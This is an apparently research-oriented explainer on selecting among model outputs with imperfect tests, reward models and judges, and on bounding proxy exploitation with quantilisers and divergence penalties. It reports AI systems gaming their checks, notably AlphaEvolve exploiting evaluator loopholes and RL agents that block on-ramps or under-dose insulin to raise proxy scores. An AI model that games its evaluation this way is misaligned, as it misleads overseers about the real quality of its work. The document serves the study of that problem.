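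In programming, tests can select among a model's attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. But the same tests both selected the programs and marked them, so the 56% is coverage, the share of bugs for which at least one attempt passed. Someone with a new bug would first have to write equally good tests. Even on SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different results on the same code. In another benchmark, CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the benchmark lists as correct.

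### The ceiling from false acceptances

Suppose that a verifier accepts every correct answer and also accepts a wrong answer with probability $f$, the false-acceptance rate. Each sample is correct with probability $p$. The next sample is then correct and accepted with probability $p$, and wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. If the verifier rejects it, the engineer draws again under the same conditions. The accepted answer is therefore correct with probability

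$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

whichever draw it comes from. At $f=0.05$, this is about 51% for $p=0.05$ and 95% for $p=0.5$. Extra samples only raise the chance that some answer passes. With $s=p+(1-p)f$, the chance of ending up with a correct answer after at most $N$ samples is

$$\frac{p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula and extends it to several generators. The table uses $p=f=0.05$.

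| Samples | A correct answer is among them | Some answer passes | The engineer gets a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 64% | 33% |
| 30 | 79% | 95% | 49% |
| 100 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The last column never falls, unlike best-of-n with a reward model that overrates rare bad answers. But the column stops rising at 51%, while coverage approaches 100%.

Harder problems need a stricter verifier. For 99% of accepted answers to be correct at $p=0.05$, the verifier can accept at most about one in 1,900 wrong answers, and at $p=0.001$, at most about one in 99,000. A check that was good enough for easier problems is therefore no longer good enough when an engineer draws more samples to solve harder ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same formula to collecting training data, where a weaker generator leaves a larger share of wrong answers among those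 that pass.

False rejections also lower the ceiling if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. In the example with $p=f=0.05$, a verifier that rejects half of the correct answers lowers the ceiling from 51% to 34%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, consider false rejections less serious than false acceptances because the engineer can draw more samples, but that is right only if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

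### Easy and hard problems

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of false acceptances on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to decide whether an accepted program was correct. One task was to write a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote one that also converted them to integers. The program passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the larger set, which included decimals.

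Accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. For some models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of samples would have let those models catch up.

The researchers also asked how many attempts would be best if computation were free. They gave one point for accepting a correct program, gave nothing if no program passed, and deducted $c$ points for accepting a wrong one. The best number of attempts was often below 10. With a penalty of four points, it was at most five for each of four models, and with high enough penalties it was zero. For some model families, the best number was much higher at low penalties, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

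Such a limit appears when some problems are hard and the engineer can't tell which. On a single problem, every attempt has the same expected reward, $p-c(1-p)f$, so the engineer should either keep trying until something passes or never start. With a mix of problems, most of the easy ones have an accepted answer after one or two attempts. The problems that remain are mostly hard, so wrong answers make up more of what passes.

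Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval with a simple model of this kind. In it, 58% of the tasks are easy and 87% of the samples for them are correct. The other 42% are hard and only 13% of samples are correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formula above, an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on easy tasks and 37% of the time on hard ones. Allowing different numbers of attempts gives these results:

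| Attempts allowed | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Net reward, c = 1 | Net reward, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 0.449 | 0.339 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 0.472 | 0.301 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 0.461 | 0.251 |
| no limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0.432 | 0.149 |

The chance of a correct program rises with every attempt, but the net reward eventually falls. If a wrong program carries a penalty of one point, it is worth stopping after the second attempt; with a penalty of two points, it is worth stopping after the first. If a wrong program were no worse than no program, there would be no reason to stop. Accuracy among accepted programs also falls with more attempts, from 84% to 72%.

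The false-acceptance rate depends on the generator as well as the tests, so an engineer who switches to a stronger generator can't assume that the old rate still applies. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right. This is compatible with the result that weak models' accepted programs are more often wrong, because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. For example, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 95% of the strong model's.

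### Spending computation on the verifier

Computation can also go into checking each answer more thoroughly. With $p=f=0.05$, a second check whose errors are independent of the first lowers the false-acceptance rate to 0.0025 and raises the ceiling from 51% to 95%. But if 1% of wrong answers pass every possible check, the false-acceptance rate can't fall below 0.01 and the ceiling can't exceed 84%.

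Language models acting as judges share many of their errors. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on answers that Llama 3.1 70B gave to mathematics problems (MATH-500) and advanced science questions (GPQA). A third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Iyengar also compared a single call to a random judge with a majority vote over nine such calls. In mathematics, the vote raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and success hardly changed. On the science questions, the vote raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and success rose by 1.2 percentage points with four answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

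Iyengar proves that, for a single problem and unlimited samples, extra votes from judges raise the maximum accuracy only if they lower the acceptance rate for wrong answers relative to the rate for correct ones. A majority vote amplifies the judges' most common verdict, so it can't correct an error that most of them make.

Combining different kinds of verifier can work better than the judges, but success in one subject doesn't guarantee success in another. Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers, selected correct answers to 86–93% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On the science questions, it reached only about 43%, while a single judge call reached 46–49%. These answers came from a model released in 2024, so the percentages may not describe current judges.

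Some newer verifiers reason about an answer before judging it. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), one component looks for specific errors in a solution, and another takes 16 votes to decide whether each suspected error is real. Dividing the solution into smaller pieces takes more computation but gives the first component more chances to find a mistake. As the pieces got smaller, the share of wrong solutions detected rose and then levelled off, under a fixed limit on how many correct solutions the method could reject.

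A verifier can lower the success rate if there are too few answers to choose from. Iyengar reports that software agents fixed 32.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per bug. Discarding every fix that a language model rated less than 50% likely to be correct lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier threw out some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. With four or more attempts per bug, a strict threshold became worthwhile.

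Engineers therefore have to measure how many samples to draw, and precise measurements require many generated answers. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) examined 185 sets of answers with verifier scores. In the median set, the accuracy of best-of-n came within about three percentage points of its highest value by n = 10. Choosing n by the highest point on a measured curve also brings back the optimizer's curse, because that point is probably high partly by chance. To guard against this, an engineer needs error bounds that hold for every n at once. For 100 questions and n up to 64, a standard method would need 192,000 generated answers to get within three points with 95% confidence, while Sarkar and Baichoo's method needed 79,133.

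### Evolutionary search and loose checks

The calculations above assume independent samples. An evolutionary search instead builds new candidates from earlier ones that scored well, so a fault in the check can affect all later candidates. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts FunSearch, an evolutionary search system, among the first to obtain results on open mathematical problems with a language model. FunSearch's successor is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind.

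A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is ordinary code that runs a program and scores it. A language model writes altered versions of the better programs, the evaluator scores them, and the best become the starting point for the next round. For most mathematical problems, each program is itself a search method with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can. One call to the language model can then lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

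Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved several. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

They also reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the evaluator. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator tested a condition only at selected points when it should hold everywhere. For instance, $\cos(2000\pi x)$ equals 1 at every multiple of 0.001, so a program that samples only those points would classify the function as always positive and compute its integral from 0 to 1 as 1. In fact, the function is negative half the time and the integral is zero. Other loopholes came from calls to cheap, unreliable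 language models within an evaluator.

The clearest case came from the first problem they attempted, which was to find a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself for every shift between 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every run eventually produced a highly irregular function that exploited the numerical method and received an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues say that they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of fixed width. The overlap of such a function with its shifted copy changes linearly between multiples of the step width, so a program can find the smallest overlap exactly by calculating it at finitely many shifts.

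For other problems they made the check more precise. In one, they compared a fast evaluator that used rounded arithmetic with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. In a problem related to sphere packing, they could not trust the evaluator until it used extended precision and exact fractions.

The evaluator for the 593 spheres added up the amounts by which they overlapped, and the search used this total to measure its progress. Because of rounding, the total might never reach exactly zero, but once it was below about $10^{-20}$, known mathematical results could be used to prove that an exact arrangement existed. The final claim depended on this proof rather than on the approximate score.

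Results that had to hold for infinitely many cases also needed a proof. Georgiev and colleagues looked for small sets that contain a line in every direction, in finite number systems based on a prime number. AlphaEvolve's evaluator could test a construction only on a limited list of primes. Another system, Deep Think, proposed a proof and a formula for the size of the sets, and the researchers compared the formula with the measured sizes. In one three-dimensional case, a third system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof line by line. The four-dimensional proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check them by hand.

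### Which checks keep paying

More computation keeps improving results when the check never accepts a wrong answer. The success rate then rises with coverage, up to 100%, as long as the generator has some chance of producing an answer that passes. Proof checkers and exact calculations are nearly this reliable, but they can't help a generator that never finds a solution. In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, eight Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem.

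An imperfect check can also remain useful as engineers sample more programs, if extra computation makes it stricter. A wrong program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, but one that fails on a single input in a million will pass them 99.9% of the time. Engineers who sample more programs will find more with such rare failures, so they need tests aimed at rare cases as well as more random tests. If an exact check exists but is slow, a faster one can run first. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is correct, and the fast check accepts every correct candidate and 1% of wrong ones. The slow check then has to run on only about 11 candidates in a thousand.

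More checking does not correct a wrong specification. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, and a proof checker could confirm that it does. Even when the check is exact, the specification is still a proxy for what the programmer wants.

Language models that write their own tests can make a similar mistake. *Verification Trap* (2026) examines programming tasks in which the verifier's tests rest on a false premise. It measures how often the verifier, choosing among 64 programs, picked a wrong one when a correct one was available. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 made almost no difference to this rate on HumanEval+ and only a modest difference on MBPP. Tests from someone who doesn't share the premise, such as the person who asked for the program,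 would be more likely to expose it.

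## Limiting selection with a trusted base distribution

Many objectives, such as helpfulness, have no reliable test. An engineer may still have a source of outputs that are nearly always tolerable, such as a well-tested language model or a record of what competent people did. The engineer can then use the proxy to choose among those outputs, provided there is a limit on how much more likely any output can become than it was under the original source. This limit works even if nobody knows where the proxy's errors are.

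### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A q-quantiliser ranks the outputs of the base distribution by proxy score and returns a random one from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests a base distribution of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. An AI told to reduce cancer rates could succeed by spreading another fatal illness, but people hardly ever do that, so a quantiliser would be unlikely to do it either.

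Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base probability of output $y$ and $Q(y)$ its probability under the quantiliser. Outputs in the top fraction have their probability divided by $q$, and all others drop to zero. An output that straddles the boundary gets something in between. So $Q(y)\le\pi_0(y)/q$ for every output, and for any cost $c(y)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,c(y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]}{q}$$

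If one base output in 10,000 is a failure, a 0.01-quantiliser fails at most once in 100 outputs. It reaches that rate only if the proxy ranks every failure in the top 1%. An exhaustive search could return the same text every time, even if the base model writes that text only once in $10^{40}$ outputs. The quantiliser would return it with a probability of at most $10^{-38}$.

Best-of-$n$ similarly raises the expected cost by at most a factor of $n$, because the cost of the chosen output is no larger than the total cost of all $n$ draws, which averages $n$ times the base cost. If the base distribution fails once in 10,000 outputs, best-of-100 therefore fails at most once in 100. The same argument covers a quantiliser built from samples, which draws $N$ outputs and picks one at random from the best $k$. Its expected cost is at most $N/k$ times the base cost, and best-of-$n$ is the case $k=1$.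 If failures score highest, best-of-10,000 returns a failure 63% of the time, while a random pick from the best 100 of 10,000 draws does so at most 1% of the time.

A quantiliser gets the highest average proxy score of any policy that multiplies no output's base probability by more than $1/q$, because it applies that full factor to the highest-scoring outputs. A policy that exceeded the limit for some output would lose the guarantee, since that output might account for all the harm. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, the 0.01-quantiliser's answers are worth 1.88 on average, compared with 1.77 for best-of-100.

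The proof requires a cost that is never negative, and an ordinary proxy error isn't one, because the proxy may also underrate outputs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's guarantee to this case. Suppose the proxy overrates base outputs by at most $k$ on average and never underrates an output by more than $c$. Then $c$ plus the overestimate is never negative, and applying the bound to it gives

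$$\text{true value}\;\ge\;\text{proxy score}-\frac kq-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

on average. Suppose the proxy underrates 99% of outputs by one point and overrates the other 1% by 99 points. Its average error over the base distribution is zero, but if the overrated outputs score highest, a 0.01-quantiliser returns nothing else and falls short by 99 points. Carey also proves that when the error has no limit in either direction, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee.

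Carey tested quantilisers in three simple simulations, training each on the best-scoring fraction of recorded human play. In one, the proxy was how far a hopping robot leaned forward, and an agent that maximised the proxy leaned until it fell over. Maximising the proxy gave a low true score in all three simulations, and the quantilisers did better. A 0.01-quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on a car-driving task and on video pinball, even though pinball was the only task where the error met the conditions of the guarantee. One possible reason is a lack of data, since the best eighth of 380 pinball games is fewer than 50.

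### Repeated use, unsafe bases and lost opportunities

The bound applies to one decision. If each decision has a 1% chance of failure, 100 independent decisions have a 63% chance of at least one failure, whereas the base distribution would have a 1% chance over the same 100 decisions. The risk can be even greater when the harm comes from a combination of decisions. Suppose a dangerous plan has ten steps and the base distribution takes each one 10% of the time, so it carries out the whole plan once in ten billion attempts. A 0.1-quantiliser that decides each step separately may take every step with certainty. If it ranks complete plans instead, it chooses the dangerous one with a probability of at most one in a billion.

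MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions in which the reward at each step includes an unknown penalty. It also describes a polynomial-time algorithm. Planning a whole sequence at once preserves the bound, but it requires a base distribution over sequences.

The guarantee also depends on how often the base distribution produces failures. If 2% of base outputs are failures, the upper bound on a 0.01-quantiliser's failure rate is 200%, which is too high to be informative. Showing that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 outputs without a single failure, and someone has to be able to recognise failures. The result may not carry over to a new setting, where the same model or people would behave differently.

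The limit on rare disasters also limits rare successes. If the base distribution produces a brilliant answer once in a million outputs, a 0.01-quantiliser returns it at most once in 10,000. Returning it half the time would require multiplying its base probability by 500,000. If the quantiliser could do that, and the base failure rate were one in 10,000, the guarantee would no longer put any limit on the failure rate.

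Another objection is that an agent content with a good result might build a second agent that maximises the proxy, since that would produce a good result too. MIRI replies that a quantiliser is unlikely to do this if delegating to a maximiser is rare in the base distribution. Safety again depends on the base distribution, because if people routinely hand such tasks to powerful optimisers, the quantiliser may do so too.

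### The exponentially tilted distribution

A KL penalty limits the average departure from the base distribution instead of the largest one. Suppose the agent maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, where $r$ is the proxy score. Define

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

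$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the last divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$, so the exponentially tilted distribution $\pi_\beta$ is the unique solution. If scores lie between 0 and $R$, $\pi_\beta$ multiplies any output's base probability by at most $e^{R/\beta}$, which is about 148 when $R=1$ and $\beta=0.2$. If scores have no upper limit, this factor can grow without limit, which is how heavy-tailed errors can make the penalty ineffective.

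Sampling directly from $\pi_\beta$ is impractical for text because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. Soft best-of-n approximates it by drawing n answers and picking answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. Aouad and colleagues used the same kind of reweighting. If three answers score 1, 2 and 3, $\lambda=1$ gives them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, and $\lambda=5$ gives the top one 99%. At $\lambda=0$ the choice is uniformly random, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

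If scores lie between 0 and $R$, soft best-of-n can raise the cost by at most a factor of $n$ or $e^{\lambda R}$, whichever is smaller. With $\lambda$ fixed, drawing more answers brings the choice closer to the tilted distribution, and the increase in cost still can't exceed a factor of $e^{\lambda R}$. However, $\lambda$ has to be tuned as well as $n$.

### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues propose a method with one continuous setting, $\mu$. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, generates that many answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As before, replace scores with their quantiles in the base distribution. The extra draw guarantees at least one answer, and the probability that all of them lie below quantile $u$ is

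$$u\,\mathbb{E}[u^{N}]=u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)},\qquad N\sim\mathrm{Poisson}(\mu)$$

The winner's quantile therefore has density $(1+\mu u)e^{-\mu(1-u)}$. This is highest at $u=1$, where it equals $\mu+1$, the average number of answers generated. Best-of-Poisson thus has the same worst-case factor as best-of-n when both generate the same number of answers on average.

Khalaf and colleagues show numerically that, for the same average quantile, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted distribution. A small change removes even this gap. Draw the number of answers from a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$ and draw again whenever it is zero, instead of adding one. Averaging the best-of-n densities $nu^{n-1}$ over this distribution gives

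$$\frac{1}{1-e^{-\lambda}}\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!}\,nu^{n-1}=\frac{\lambda e^{\lambda u}}{e^\lambda-1}$$

which is exactly the tilted distribution for quantile scores.

The practical gain is modest, because ordinary best-of-n is never more than about 0.023 nats above the tilted distribution. The main advantage is that $\mu$ need not be a whole number, which matters when the best n is small. Khalaf and colleagues also present Best-of-Poisson as a substitute for penalised reinforcement learning, but this holds only if the reinforcement learning uses quantiles as its reward.

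### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, also by Khalaf and colleagues, chooses the setting for any of these methods. It needs a sample of answers with both a proxy score and a true value. The program first converts the proxy scores to quantiles, which gives an estimate of the true value at each point in the ranking, $r_t(u)$. It then computes how the expected true value would change if the selection became slightly harder, and looks for the setting where that change is zero. For best-of-n the condition is

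$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

The program treats n as continuous, solves the equation with a standard root-finding method and rounds the answer. For soft best-of-n, it simulates many sets of n quantiles and finds the $\lambda$ at which the average within-set covariance between quantile and true value is zero.

In one of their examples, the true value is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, scaled so that its highest value is 1. It rises until just past the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. The expected true value under best-of-n is proportional to $n/((n+12)(n+13))$, which is highest at $n=\sqrt{156}\approx12.5$. The expected true value is 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, and 0.27 at n = 100.

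Khalaf and colleagues first tested the approach on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, using a proxy that they deliberately made wrong among its top-scoring outputs. Even when the fault affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ scored about 10% higher than best-of-n from about n = 50. They then trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 labels from a gold model, some with a quarter of the labels randomised, and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where the best-of-n score rose and then fell, well-tuned soft best-of-n reached the same peak, but no higher, and stayed almost level as n grew. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting ignored the proxy.

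Tuning therefore prevents the loss caused by oversampling but doesn't make the proxy more informative, much as a KL penalty acted like early stopping in the gold-model experiments. It also needs true values, which the engineer was using a proxy to avoid collecting. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once with a stronger model as judge, but HedgeTune then optimises for that judge. The calibration has to cover the top of the ranking well, because at n = 100, 63% of winners come from the top 1%, and a random sample of 1,000 has only about ten such answers. Since the expected true value can have more than one turning point, the root that the program finds may not be the best setting.

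### Why chi-squared controls rare outputs

The chi-squared divergence measures the average squared change in relative probability:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]-1$$

Raising the probability of a rare output from $p_0$ to a much larger $p$ adds about $p^2/p_0$ to the chi-squared divergence but only about $p\log(p/p_0)$ to the KL divergence. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the model raised the probability of an extreme score from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-3}$ with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. The same change gives a chi-squared divergence of a million.

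The table shows how much protection each limit gives. The limits are set to the values for a 0.01-quantiliser, which multiplies probabilities by at most 100 and has a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. Each row gives the highest possible failure rate for a policy that stays within one of these limits.

| What the engineer limits | Limit | Base failure rate of 1 in 10,000 | Base failure rate of 1 in a million |
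|---|---|---|---|
| Largest factor | 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 10% | 1% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 57% | 38% |

Making failures a hundred times rarer in the base distribution barely improves the worst case under a KL limit, but reduces it tenfold under a chi-squared limit, where it is proportional to the square root of the base failure rate.

### A guarantee from correlation

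Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this property to bound the true value. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true value is $r>0$ among the states and actions that the base policy produces, and they speak of reward hacking when optimising the proxy makes the true value lower than the base policy's. Let $\Delta_S$ be the gain in proxy score over the base policy and $\Delta_X$ the gain in true value, each in standard deviations of the base distribution. Their theorem states that

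$$\Delta_X\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\Delta_S-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

To prove the theorem, let $S$ and $X$ be the proxy score and true value, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base distribution. Then $S-rX$ has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of a quantity by at most the square root of the product of its base variance and $\chi^2$. Applying this to $S-rX$ gives $\Delta_S-r\Delta_X\le\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the result.

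An agent can therefore maximise the proxy score minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and if the right-hand side is positive, the true value has risen. But the theorem guarantees a gain only when selection is mild. In the example with independent normal errors, the correlation is 0.71. Sampling from the top half of answers has a guaranteed gain of 0.13 standard deviations and an actual gain of 0.56. For the top 1%, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most 6.2, while the true value rises by 1.88. Guaranteeing a gain at the top 1% would require a correlation above 0.96. Estimating the correlation also requires true values for a sample of ordinary outputs.

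For an agent that makes many decisions in sequence, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the divergence to the states and actions the agent visits (its occupancy measure), not to its choice in each state. This addresses plans that are dangerous even though each step looks ordinary. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. For a language model that writes a single answer, the two ways of applying the divergence are equivalent.

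The experiments compared penalties in five settings. One was a traffic simulation in which the proxy was average speed, and an agent without a penalty blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could move freely. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visited states and actions | Chi-squared on visited states and actions |
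|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse seen without one. Penalising visited states instead of actions made the largest difference for glucose, while changing from KL to chi-squared mattered most for the tomato-watering robot. For the language model, the advantage of chi-squared was 0.13, smaller than the spread of 0.27 between runs with the KL penalty. KL did slightly better than chi-squared in a variant of the pandemic experiment that counted only visited states, without actions. The results are stronger evidence for penalising visited states than for using chi-squared.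 Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward.

### Coverage and the decline of best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how good the choice can be if the engineer knows only the proxy's average accuracy. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of the proxy over base outputs, and compare the agent with some better policy $\pi^*$. The coverage coefficient of that policy is

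$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]=1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

A low coefficient means the base model already produces the better policy's answers fairly often. If 1% of the base model's answers are correct and $\pi^*$ picks among those at random, $C$ is 100.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy's average error on the answers of $\pi^*$ is at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 0.1. Huang and colleagues prove that, whatever algorithm the engineer uses, there are true values and proxies with the given error for which the agent does at least $\frac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ worse than some policy with coverage of at most $C$. More computation can't remove this loss, because the proxy doesn't contain the information needed to avoid it.

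For best-of-n, no answer becomes more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error on chosen answers can grow to $n\varepsilon^2$. If true values lie between 0 and $R$, and n is large enough for the draws to include good answers, the loss relative to $\pi^*$ is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With more draws, the first term falls because a good answer is more likely to be among them, but the second grows because so is an answer that the proxy badly overrates. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets a proxy score of 1, while the proxy scores all other answers correctly and none above 0.9. The proxy's root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but best-of-10,000 returns a worthless answer 63% of the time, and best-of-100,000 almost always does.

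Balancing the two terms gives a loss proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the best possible loss is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Making the proxy's error a thousand times smaller therefore reduces the first loss only a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues prove that for every n, there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-n does no better than the $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ rate.

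Best-of-n reaches the faster rate if the largest value of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)$ is small, and not just its average, the coverage coefficient. For example, suppose a policy usually follows the base model but returns one particular answer once in a thousand outputs, while the base model writes it once in a million. The largest ratio is then about 1,000, but the coverage coefficient is only about 2. When answers are either right or wrong and $\pi^*$ picks at random among the right ones, the two are equal and well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

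### Inference-time pessimism

The remedy of Huang and colleagues separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. Their target is the policy that maximises the average proxy score minus $\frac\beta2\chi^2$, which is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

with $\lambda$ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Where tilting raises the odds exponentially with the score, this policy raises them in a straight line and never returns an answer that scores below $\lambda$. The algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows:

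1. Draw $N$ answers and score them.
2. Find the $\lambda$ at which the multipliers $\max(0,(r-\lambda)/\beta)$ average 1 over these answers.
3. Draw further answers and accept each with probability $(r-\lambda)/(R-\lambda)$, or zero if the score is below $\lambda$. Return the first one accepted.
4. If $N$ attempts bring no acceptance, return one more draw from the base model.

If proxy scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.005$, then $\lambda=0.9$. The program accepts an answer scoring 0.95 with probability 0.5, and it takes about 20 draws on average to accept an answer. No answer becomes more than 20 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Once $N$ is large enough that the program almost always accepts an answer, increasing $N$ further hardly changes the result.

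The guarantee is that, for large enough $N$, the loss relative to $\pi^*$ is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

With $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, all three terms are equal and the loss matches the best possible rate. The bound doesn't get worse as $N$ grows, a property that Huang and colleagues call scaling-monotonic. True value may still fall to the guaranteed level if it was higher by luck at a smaller $N$. Setting $\beta$ this way requires knowing $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which are usually unknown. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to $R/\beta$, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas sampling from the tilted distribution by the same accept-or-reject method can take $e^{R/\beta}$ samples, or nearly 500 million when $R/\beta=20$.

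In tests on mathematics and science questions, Huang and colleagues compared best-of-8,192 with their algorithm at the same budget. On school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered the base model's accuracy by 5.6%, while the algorithm raised it by 0.9%. Across three sets of questions and four reward models, the algorithm did better in eight of twelve cases, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues point out that the answers were simply right or wrong, a setting in which best-of-n should do well according to their theory. However, the comparison favours their algorithm in another way, because they used the best $\beta$ for it but kept n at 8,192. A well-chosen n might have avoided much of the loss in accuracy.

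### What each limit assumes and gives up

| Method | What the engineer must know | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | The base failure rate | Failures rise by at most a factor of 1/q |
| Best-of-n | The base failure rate | Failures rise by at most a factor of n |
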